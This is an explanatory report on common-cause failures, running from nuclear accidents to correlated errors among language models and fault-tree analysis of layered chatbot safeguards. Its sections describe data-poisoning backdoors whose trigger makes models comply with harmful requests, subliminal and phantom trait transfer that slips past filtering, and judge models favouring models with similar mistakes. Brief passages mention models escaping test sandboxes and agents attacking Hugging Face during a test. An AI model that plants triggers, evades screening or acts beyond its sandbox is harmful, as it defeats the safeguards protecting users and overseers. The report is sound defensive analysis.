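# Finding shared failures in AI systems: analysis before release and review after incidents

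## What a common-cause failure is, and two ways of finding one

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more components or systems fail from one cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Nuclear risk analysts have studied them since the early 1970s, according to the textbook chapter *Common-Cause Failures*, and engineers in aviation and in Norwegian offshore oil and gas later studied them closely too. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a harmful output or action, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. If one defect can disable all the safeguards, having several adds much less safety than it seems to.

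A traveller with an early flight sets two alarm clocks in case one fails. This is redundancy, which means having several components for one function so that one can fail without loss of the function. Both clocks run on mains power, so an overnight power cut stops them both and the traveller misses the flight. The power cut is the root cause, the condition that started the failure and whose removal would have prevented it. The mains supply is the coupling factor, the shared feature that lets one root cause affect several components. Adding a battery clock would have helped, but not a third mains clock. If the traveller had instead misread the ticket and set every clock two hours late, the battery clock would have failed too, because the coupling factor would have been the person who set them.

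AI systems have coupling factors of both kinds. Two models may run on the same cloud service, learn from the same dataset, or be tested by the same contractor. A developer may also build a chatbot and the filter that checks it from the same base model, which is a trained model used to make other models or safeguards. An error in how the base model processes a request could then let that request past both the chatbot's refusal training and the filter.

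### Why independence matters

Suppose a developer places two filters between a model and its users, and each filter misses 1 harmful request in 100. Out of a million harmful requests, the first filter lets 10,000 through. The 1-in-100 figure does not settle how many of those the second filter will catch. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one filter makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, the second filter misses 1 in 100 of the remaining 10,000. That leaves 100 requests, or 1 in 10,000 overall. If both filters miss exactly the same requests, all 10,000 get through and the second filter has added nothing. The general rule is

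$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first has missed})$$

If the filters fail independently, the last term is the second filter's overall miss rate, 0.01. If the second filter misses half of what got past the first, both filters miss 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of requests, or 1 in 200, which is fifty times the rate under independence. The last term can also be below 0.01 if the second filter is strong where the first is weak. A developer who tests the filters separately and multiplies their miss rates is therefore assuming independence without measuring it. Measuring it requires running both filters on the same requests and counting the ones that both miss.

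Adding more filters does not solve this problem. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, Jones (2025) points out that no amount of redundancy can bring the total failure probability below the probability of the common cause. Jones says common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures (reliability engineers call this share the beta factor). If that held for the two filters, 1 request in 1,000 would get past both from the shared cause alone, and would also get past a third and fourth filter with the same weakness. Jones is describing engineered equipment, and there is no particular reason to expect the same share for AI safeguards. But Jones's observation that complete failures of highly redundant systems are usually common-cause failures probably does apply to them, because independent faults almost never disable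 every unit at once.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same arithmetic to defence in depth, the practice of combining several AI safety techniques so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, a single technique that fails once in 100 cases would be safer than all ten.

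Dung and Mai then checked seven techniques against seven general conditions under which a technique might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. One condition, which has little to do with the technology, is that a developer may be unwilling to pay the "safety tax", the cost in money or performance of making a system safe. That could weaken many safeguards at once. The analysis is theoretical and gives a reason to doubt that the techniques fail independently, but it doesn't provide a number for the formula above.

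Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a less reliable technique over a more reliable one if the less reliable one fails under different conditions. In the earlier example, adding a second filter that misses 1 request in 20, independently of the first, would bring the joint miss rate to 1 in 2,000. The second filter with a 1-in-100 miss rate left the joint rate at 1 in 200 because its misses overlapped heavily with those of the first.

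### Before release and after an incident

Developers and regulators can find a shared cause in two ways. Forward analysis means identifying possible failures and estimating their likelihood before a system is released. Analysts start with a description of the system and what each part depends on, then add failure records for similar parts and estimates of human error. They produce a list of ways the system could fail, each with a probability that may be very rough. Post-incident review means establishing, after a failure or near miss, what happened, why, and what else the cause could affect. A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but could foreseeably have done so. Reviewers work from logs, damaged equipment, testimony and earlier incident reports. They produce a sequence of events, an account of its causes and, usually, recommendations for other systems.

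Analysis before release can cover a failure that has never happened, if somebody thinks of it. Investigators reviewing an incident can find a cause that nobody had thought of, though by then it has already done damage or come close.

Release is the point at which a developer makes an AI system available to people outside the organisation that built and tested it. The developer may offer it through an app or an interface that other companies build on, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. The route affects what a later review can achieve, because a developer can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that others have copied. An AI system often has no single release date. Developers may start with a few customers, swap in a new version under the same product name, or make a routine adjustment to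 a filter, and any of these changes can introduce a dependency that the original analysis did not cover.

A model can also cause harm before release. During training or testing, it may already be running code and using tools, and if the barrier around the test environment has a hole, the model can act on outside systems, as happened in the test-environment incidents of summer 2026. Staff may also use a model internally long before any customer does. Some of the forward analysis therefore has to happen before training and testing begin.

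### The nuclear origin

The best-known early forward analysis on a large scale is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its document number. The US Atomic Energy Commission started it in 1972, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the new federal regulator, took it over in January 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people, who put in some 70 person-years at a cost of about four million dollars. They had to estimate the risk because they could not measure it from experience, since none of the roughly 50 commercial plants of the relevant type operating in the United States had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity.

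Rasmussen's team defined thousands of possible accident paths, partly with fault trees. These are diagrams that show which combinations of smaller failures would produce an unwanted event. The team also needed failure rates for pumps, valves and pipes. Reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years, with too few failures to calculate most of these rates, so the team took most of them from wider industry, including fossil-fuel and chemical plants. Most of the rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, which means a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year among 100 reactors.

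The team spent a substantial part of its effort on shared failures, which it called "common mode failures". The NRC study uses the term for multiple failures that result from a single event. Its examples include an outside event, a defective manufacturing process and one human operator working on several components. The team warned that analysts can make serious errors by assuming that all failures are independent. Where the failure of one system would disable others, the team replaced the product of several small probabilities with the single probability of the first failure, which often raised the estimate for that accident significantly. The two filters needed the same correction. The team also found that in many cases human error, testing and maintenance contributed more to a system's failure probability than the hardware did. It conceded that it could not prove it had covered every path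 to an accident.

A real common-cause failure occurred on 22 March 1975, before the final version came out that October. A fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, in the room where cables spread out beneath the control room shared by two reactors. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists (Lochbaum, 2016), the fire damaged power and control cables for safety systems and their backups, and it disabled all of the emergency core cooling systems on Unit 1 and most of those on Unit 2. The coupling factor was location. The plant had several ways of cooling each core, but their cables ran close enough together for one fire to reach them.

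Soon after the fire, the NRC set up a special group to carry out a post-incident review. The group published its conclusions the following February in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976). Other NRC offices had already investigated the incident itself and reviewed the plant's safety, so the group could concentrate on lessons for the future. Its members did not think every plant needed every change, and they asked for attention to the details of each plant's design. The regulator had issued the construction permit in 1966, and the group acknowledged that many things that now seemed evident had not been evident before the fire. One member, Saul Levine, had also been staff director of the Rasmussen study, so the communities behind the two methods overlapped.

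### Three Mile Island: two warnings and one accident

The first good comparison of the two methods came four years later. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but then failed to close. Water escaped for more than two hours. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the official inquiry, describes how this minor incident led to severe core damage. An indicator light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency cooling water came on automatically. But the water level appeared high in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the system, and the operators had learned in training to fear overfilling. They cut the flow from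 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for extended periods, and the commission estimated that the cladding failed on 90 percent of the fuel rods. The core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow of cooling water.

The valve and the cooling system failed for different reasons, so this accident alone is not a clear common-cause failure. The shared failure appears across plants. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. There too, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. They were lucky that the reactor was running at 9 percent of full power and that a second valve closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. Crews at the two plants had made the same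 mistake eighteen months apart, which suggests that the coupling factor lay in the reactor design and the instructions that came with it.

The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC both investigated the Davis-Besse event, but according to the Kemeny Commission, neither told other plants before the Three Mile Island accident what operators should do in that situation. The operating companies also did not hear about three warnings. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote internally that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out the likelihood of such an operator error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent the manufacturer and the regulator his own analysis of the misleading water level.

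Forward analysis had given a warning too. The Kemeny Commission found that Rasmussen's team had analysed equipment failures and human errors of the kind that occurred at Three Mile Island. The team had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks around which regulators designed their safety reviews, and could have equally serious consequences. The commission also said that, on the study's figures, such an accident should have been expected within the 400-odd reactor-years that American plants had by then accumulated. That is hard to reconcile with the study's headline estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, which implies a risk of only about 2 percent over 400 reactor-years. Presumably the commission had in mind a broader class of small-leak accidents than complete core melts. If so, the study's detailed accident paths gave cause for concern that an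 official who read only its reassuring summary would have missed.

The 1975 study showed that small leaks deserved more attention than they were getting, and Davis-Besse showed how a crew would mishandle one. But the NRC made no systematic use of the study in its design reviews, which stayed focused on large breaks. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a 1980 review by the auditors of the US Congress, covered eight investigations of the accident and noted that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time. Most had not seemed important under the agency's approach to licensing. Some allowance for hindsight is fair, since a regulator receives many warnings and an inquiry picks out the ones that came true. That allowance is harder to make for the Davis-Besse memo, which described the equipment, the error and the likely damage.

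Some other investigations of the accident named "operator error" as its fundamental cause. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators could have prevented the damage by leaving the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept this as the fundamental cause and pointed to what had confused them. If the root cause is one crew's mistake, the remedy is to retrain or replace that crew, but if it is the training and the written procedures, every plant that relies on similar ones may have the same fault and needs checking.

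## Why separately built models make the same mistakes

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have correlated errors even when rival companies build them, meaning that they err on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. A buyer who checks one company's model with another's may wrongly assume that the two will err on different inputs. Part of the reason for the correlation is that some questions are hard for every model. The models also share web text, base models, and text that other models wrote, and they receive similar training on human feedback.

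### Separate teams, coincident failures

Decades before language models, some software engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each output. The gain depends on the versions failing independently, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

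Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They considered all the versions that programmers might have written, and let θ(x) stand for the chance that a version drawn at random fails on input x. Two versions drawn separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

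$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as independence predicts. They match the prediction only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.41. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05, or 5%. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.05² = 0.25% of inputs. The actual figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%, almost seven times as high. The gap is wider with three versions, which all fail on 0.69% of inputs, about 55 times the 0.0125% expected under independence.

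No version in this example copied another, and on any single input they fail independently. But once one version has failed, the input was probably a hard one, so the chance that a second version also fails rises from 5% to 34%. Correlated errors in the measurements below therefore do not by themselves show that two models had a common ingredient, because uneven difficulty across inputs is enough to produce them.

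Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller replied in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) that the teams need not all work in the same way. If two teams use deliberately different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the numbers above stay the same but a different 10% of inputs is hard for method B, each version still fails on 5% of inputs, but both fail on only 0.09%, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. The formula doesn't show whether anyone can find such a pair of methods for a given task.

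### How often language models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has the largest count of shared errors among language models. It compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, where random picking among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face data, they did so 42% of the time, against 12.7% for random picking.

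Models can easily agree more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure also includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. If three models vote, matching wrong answers matter a great deal, because two models can outvote a correct third. If two filters run in sequence, it only matters whether both miss the same case, not how each one misses it. A measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reflects both how often models err together and whether their wrong answers match. It takes the cases in which at least one model errs and counts those in which both give the same wrong answer.

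Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predict matching errors. Two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy also predicted agreement independently. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 points more often, which made accuracy a stronger predictor of matching errors than a shared company.

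Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, and any measure of shared error has to subtract that. Their measure, called CAPA, is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the agreement two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would both be right on 81% by chance and share a wrong answer on another 0.3%, so c_exp is 0.813. If they agree on 90%, the measure is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Zero means no more agreement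 than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. A preliminary check suggested that question difficulty explained little of this trend, which is some evidence that the Eckhardt-Lee effect isn't the only cause. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish a cause.

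In the same study, nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own. Shared mistakes therefore matter when one model supervises another. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which needs no judge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The link between similarity and marks was weaker after allowing for the accuracy of the judged models, but it remained significant for all nine judges.

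Forecasting tests something other than exam knowledge. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different companies, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Between pairs of models these errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. An average of k forecasts with error correlation r is worth only k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, which for these three models comes to about 1.2. (Spiro puts it at about 1.3.)

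The outcomes of all 568 questions were already known, some as early as 2019, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged as probably leaked the 27.1% of questions that all three models answered correctly and with extreme confidence. The mean correlation on the other 414 was 0.78. The filter would miss questions whose answers were in the training data of only one or two models.

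A bigger difficulty, I think it fair to say of any such figure, lies in the measure.

Two models' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, which is enough to make the errors correlated. Two forecasters who independently guessed at random within a few points of 50% would have an error correlation close to 1. The three models did not do much better than such guessing on the 414 questions. Their average squared errors were 0.21 to 0.25, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Much of the 0.78 correlation may therefore reflect shared ignorance rather than a shared bias. Shared ignorance is still a problem for someone who consults a second model as a check, because the second model lacks the same knowledge as the first.

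The models in these studies date mostly from 2024 or earlier. The newest in one of Kim and colleagues' datasets were Llama 3.3 70b, the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, and GPT-4o mini. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint from the company KAIKAKU, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model built from all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

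Chen proves that pairwise figures do not determine how often three or more models all fail together. For example, three models might answer four questions and each get two wrong. In one case, each model misses a different question that the others get right, and all three miss the fourth. In another case, each pair of models misses a different question together, and no model misses the fourth. Every pair shares exactly one error in both cases, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

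Chen's 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer key would also make every model look wrong at once, so a few of the 17 could be faults in the benchmark. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of the reference answers used to test 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. The models' errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items.

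Newer judges share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models that choose the better of two answers. On the benchmark RewardBench, leading models from different companies had a mean error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, so using different companies' models added almost no diversity. Across all six leading judges the mean was 0.44, which by the formula above makes them equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. The correlation between a leading model and one with openly published weights was only 0.07. The contrast was weaker on a second dataset, about safety, and the experiment does not identify a cause.

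### Shared data

Developers train most language models on text from the public web, much of it the same, so a fault in that text can reach every model that learns from it. The clearest experiment concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

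Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Clean text seems to do little to weaken the attack when it is mixed with the poisoned documents.

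Souly and colleagues got similar results at a later stage of training, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. This is closer to a safeguard failure than producing gibberish is. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour, and how much it weakened depended on how the poison had entered the data.

For shared failures, the constant number of poisoned pages matters more than the small percentage of the training data they make up. If several developers collect the same 250 pages, a large model is no safer than a small one, and a single attacker could plant the same trigger in all their models. Souly and colleagues did not test this across developers, who filter their data differently and may each discard some of the pages. The largest model they tested was also much smaller than today's leading ones.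 A developer who compared two poisoned models on ordinary questions would not notice the poisoning, because both behave normally without the trigger.

Models can also share a failure because of what their training data leaves out. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study this in *Monoculture Robust Learning* as a case of algorithmic monoculture, where competing organisations rely on the same model or components and so make the same errors. An applicant turned down by one bank may then be turned down by every other bank. The paper examines whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input.

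Separately built models can make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same incomplete data. Suppose a lender trains several models on the same 1,000 past applicants, and a group of creditworthy people makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population. The chance that the dataset includes nobody from that group is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. In that case, nothing in the data distinguishes the group, and every model may reject its members, however many models the lender trains. Getting that chance below 1% takes about 4,600 applicants. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that reducing the joint failure rate on an input to γ can require an amount of data proportional to log(1/γ).

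Other errors come from chance in the training procedure, such as the random numbers it starts from. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can help with these errors. For procedures whose predictions are stable across datasets, Cohen and colleagues show that the joint failure rate on most inputs falls exponentially with the number of models. Training each model on separate data makes their errors on a given input independent, and usually needs less data than a procedure with that stability. These theorems about yes-or-no classifiers show that a gap in shared data can make all the models fail, however many there are, but not how often this happens to language models.

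### Human feedback

Most chatbots first learn from web text. People then rate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. If raters at different companies like the same things, models trained on their ratings may converge, though there is little direct evidence of this. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared Goodreads readers' reviews of 742 books with reviews that models wrote of the same books. Readers' average opinion of a book ranged from very negative to very positive, but the reviews by Llama-2-chat, which was trained on such ratings, were overwhelmingly positive. Changing the prompt or making the model's word choice more random did not restore the range of opinion.

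Wu and colleagues saw similar narrowing in several models and suspect that training on human preferences causes it. The narrowing was partly a benefit in programming tasks, because the models favoured correct and efficient solutions. But if many companies' programmers accept similar code from similar models, the same vulnerability could appear in all their products. The study measured narrow output rather than shared errors, so it is only indirect evidence that preference training leads models to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues provide a little more evidence, since the trend they found towards similar mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Spiro lists human feedback, overlapping data and similar architecture as possible causes of the correlated forecasts, but did not test any of them.

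### Shared base models and other models' outputs

The most direct cause of shared mistakes is a common base model. On Helm, two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also handles images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, as one would expect if Meta built the image model on the text model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer who had bought those two models to check each other would have gained almost nothing, and could not have learned that from public documents.

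Models with the same base can also pass traits to each other through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" with the same base model on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls, yet it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

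The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could adjust all of its weights, and 87% of the time when training could adjust only a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on to the weights. Adapters take little compute to train and are a common way to customise a model, so the stronger result comes from a realistic setup.

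Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had earlier concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of such adapters. In their experiments it disappeared when training adjusted every weight, and mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed. One student named the wolf 50% of the time under the instructions it had seen in training, but only 13% without them, compared with 9% for an untrained model. Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about adapters. They found that other ways of restricting how far the student can change also strengthen the effect, and that with far more data it appears even when training adjusts every weight. The separate finding that the effect depends on instructions suggests that a trait acquired this way may not show up in every use.

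A shared base model makes the transfer much stronger but does not appear to be necessary. Cloud and colleagues held that it was, but Feng and colleagues later found weak transfer between models with different bases, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between Pythia and OLMo, two separately developed families of research models. An experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) may explain why the transfer is weaker when the bases differ. The internal change that gives a model a trait also leaves a pattern in its unrelated outputs, and much of that pattern is specific to the model.

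Training on another model's ordinary prose can pass traits to a wider range of models. In a variant called phantom transfer, which Feng and colleagues also studied, the teacher answers everyday requests while favouring, say, the United Kingdom. Researchers then remove every answer that a second model flags as mentioning the country or hinting at the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, including students with a different base model. Follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in the filtered answers, which people and models could often spot by reading them, so the cause may be imperfect filtering rather than a hidden signal. Either way, if a developer trains a filter on text that the chatbot wrote, screening the text may not stop a fault from passing between them. However, the traits in these experiments are harmless preferences, such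 as a preference for cats, which are quite different from a blind spot for dangerous requests.

### What a developer can measure before release

Running two safeguards on the same harmful test requests shows a developer how often both miss and which requests get past both. For the two overlapping filters described earlier, about 50 of 10,000 test requests would get past both, compared with an expected one if the filters failed independently. The developer can then read those 50 and look for what they have in common, such as a language or a disguise that neither filter handles. A shared feature gives the developer something to fix and may point to a gap in the training data.

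The same test can compare candidates for a second safeguard. A filter from another company isn't necessarily the better choice, since switching companies made little difference with the RewardBench judges. A weaker model with different errors might catch more of what the first one misses, and Dung and Mai recommend this choice for safety techniques in general. With three or more safeguards, the developer has to count the requests that get past all of them, because figures for each pair can mislead.

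Scores on public benchmarks are a poor substitute for this test. Two models that pick the same wrong answer in a chemistry exam won't necessarily both miss a request for help with a weapon. Even with suitable requests, the test result depends on how common the hard ones are. In the Eckhardt-Lee example, both versions fail on 1.69% of inputs, but an attacker who finds the hard inputs and sends only those gets past both 16.8% of the time. Ordinary users may send a smaller share of hard inputs than the test contains, which would make the joint failure rate in use lower than the rate in the test.

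In the test closest to real use, Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés. Each employer ranked applicants with a language model and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas almost all would have got at least one if the employers had chosen at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates for the job, in which case the models agreed because they were right.

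## Tracing shared dependencies before release

A developer can count the requests that get past several safeguards only once those safeguards exist. Engineers in aviation and car making start earlier, while a system is still being designed. They trace what each part depends on and look for dependencies that several parts share. Most of this work is careful listing, with a little algebra partway through.

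A hypothetical chatbot has three safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, an input filter screens what the user types, and an output filter screens the answer before the user sees it. The developer made all three from the same base model and tested them on the same set of harmful requests.

### From a list of functions to a fault tree

Analysts first list the functions that must not fail. For the chatbot, one of these is keeping dangerous answers away from users. This choice determines which faults matter. Suppose both filters run on one cloud service that goes down. If the chatbot stops answering until the filters return, users are annoyed but get no dangerous answers. If it carries on without filters, as a developer might prefer in order to avoid complaints, only the refusal training still protects users.

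Analysts then list what each safeguard depends on. Software is the obvious part, but people and documents belong on the list too. Dung and Mai point out that every safety technique relies on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the safety code. For this chatbot, the list might look like this:

| Dependency | Refusal training | Input filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | yes | yes | yes |
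| Written definition of "harmful" | yes | yes | yes |
| Contractor who labelled training examples | no | yes | yes |
| Cloud service for filtering | no | yes | yes |
| Test set | yes | yes | yes |

Analysts next draw a fault tree from the top down. They start with the unwanted event, which here is a dangerous answer reaching a user. They then add its causes below and join them with one of two "gates". An AND gate means that all the causes beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The dangerous answer reaches a user only if all three safeguards miss the same request, so an AND gate joins the three failures.

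Analysts use the tree to find the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together produce the unwanted event, where removing any one failure would prevent it. This tree has only one minimal cut set, and it contains three failures, so the chatbot looks well protected on paper.

Analysts now go back to the list and mark every failure in the cut set that has a coupling factor in common with another. All three have the base model in common, so the tree needs redrawing. Let r, i and o stand for faults that belong to the refusal training, the input filter or the output filter alone, and let b stand for a blind spot in the base model that all three have inherited. Each safeguard now fails if its own fault occurs or if b does. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the top of the tree becomes

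$$(r \lor b) \land (i \lor b) \land (o \lor b) = b \lor (r \land i \land o)$$

Multiplying out the left side gives eight combinations. One is r, i and o together, and the other seven all contain b. Since b produces the unwanted event by itself, analysts strike out the longer combinations that include it. This leaves two minimal cut sets, one containing r, i and o and the other containing only b, so a single failure can cause the harm that the developer thought required three.

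The table's other rows work the same way. An error in the written definition of "harmful" is another single failure that could defeat every safeguard. If the chatbot keeps running without filters during a cloud service outage, the outage and a fault in the refusal training would together have the same effect, so they form a cut set of two.

A gap in the test set can leave a fault in the safeguards undetected, but it doesn't itself let a request through. If testing would otherwise have revealed the blind spot, harm requires both b and a gap in the test set, t, which makes two failures. If the developer had collected a separate test set for each safeguard, harm would require four failures, because all three sets would have to miss the blind spot. (This assumes that a developer who finds the blind spot in one safeguard then checks the others.) But developers can also save money by having the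 base model write the test requests. The test set is then likely to lack any kind of request that the base model doesn't recognise as harmful. In that case b causes t, and one failure is again enough for harm.

A fault tree treats each failure as either happening or not, which is a simplification. For example, further training may remove a shared blind spot from one filter but not from the others. A cut set with one member therefore shows a developer where to look, but the developer still has to run the safeguards together and estimate how likely the shared failure is.

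### Separate, diversify or accept

Once analysts have found a shared dependency, the developer can remove it by separation, which means giving each part its own version of what they shared. For example, the developer could run the two filters on different cloud services. OpenAI made similar changes in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems and tightened the isolation of untrusted code. The stricter requirements delayed research, and a significant number of jobs stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to upgraded environments.

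Separation works better for servers and networks than for models, because two copies of the base model on two clouds still have the same blind spot. To address a shared blind spot, the developer has to diversify, which means using a different kind of component for the same function. Suppose the original base model has blind spot b₁, and the output filter is now built on another company's base model, with blind spot b₂. No single fault on the diagram now defeats all three safeguards. The smallest cut sets have two members: b₁ with b₂, or b₁ with a fault in the output filter alone. The improvement is real if the two base models have different blind spots. If both learned from web text with the same gap, that gap is another single fault and belongs on the diagram too.

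A bigger change would be to add a protection that doesn't have to recognise a harmful request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes "capability limitation" in its technical report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). This includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data and making a trained model unlearn it. A chatbot that never learned how to make a nerve agent does less damage when all its filters miss the question. However, if the developer uses the old base model to pick out the dangerous material, this protection also depends on that model.

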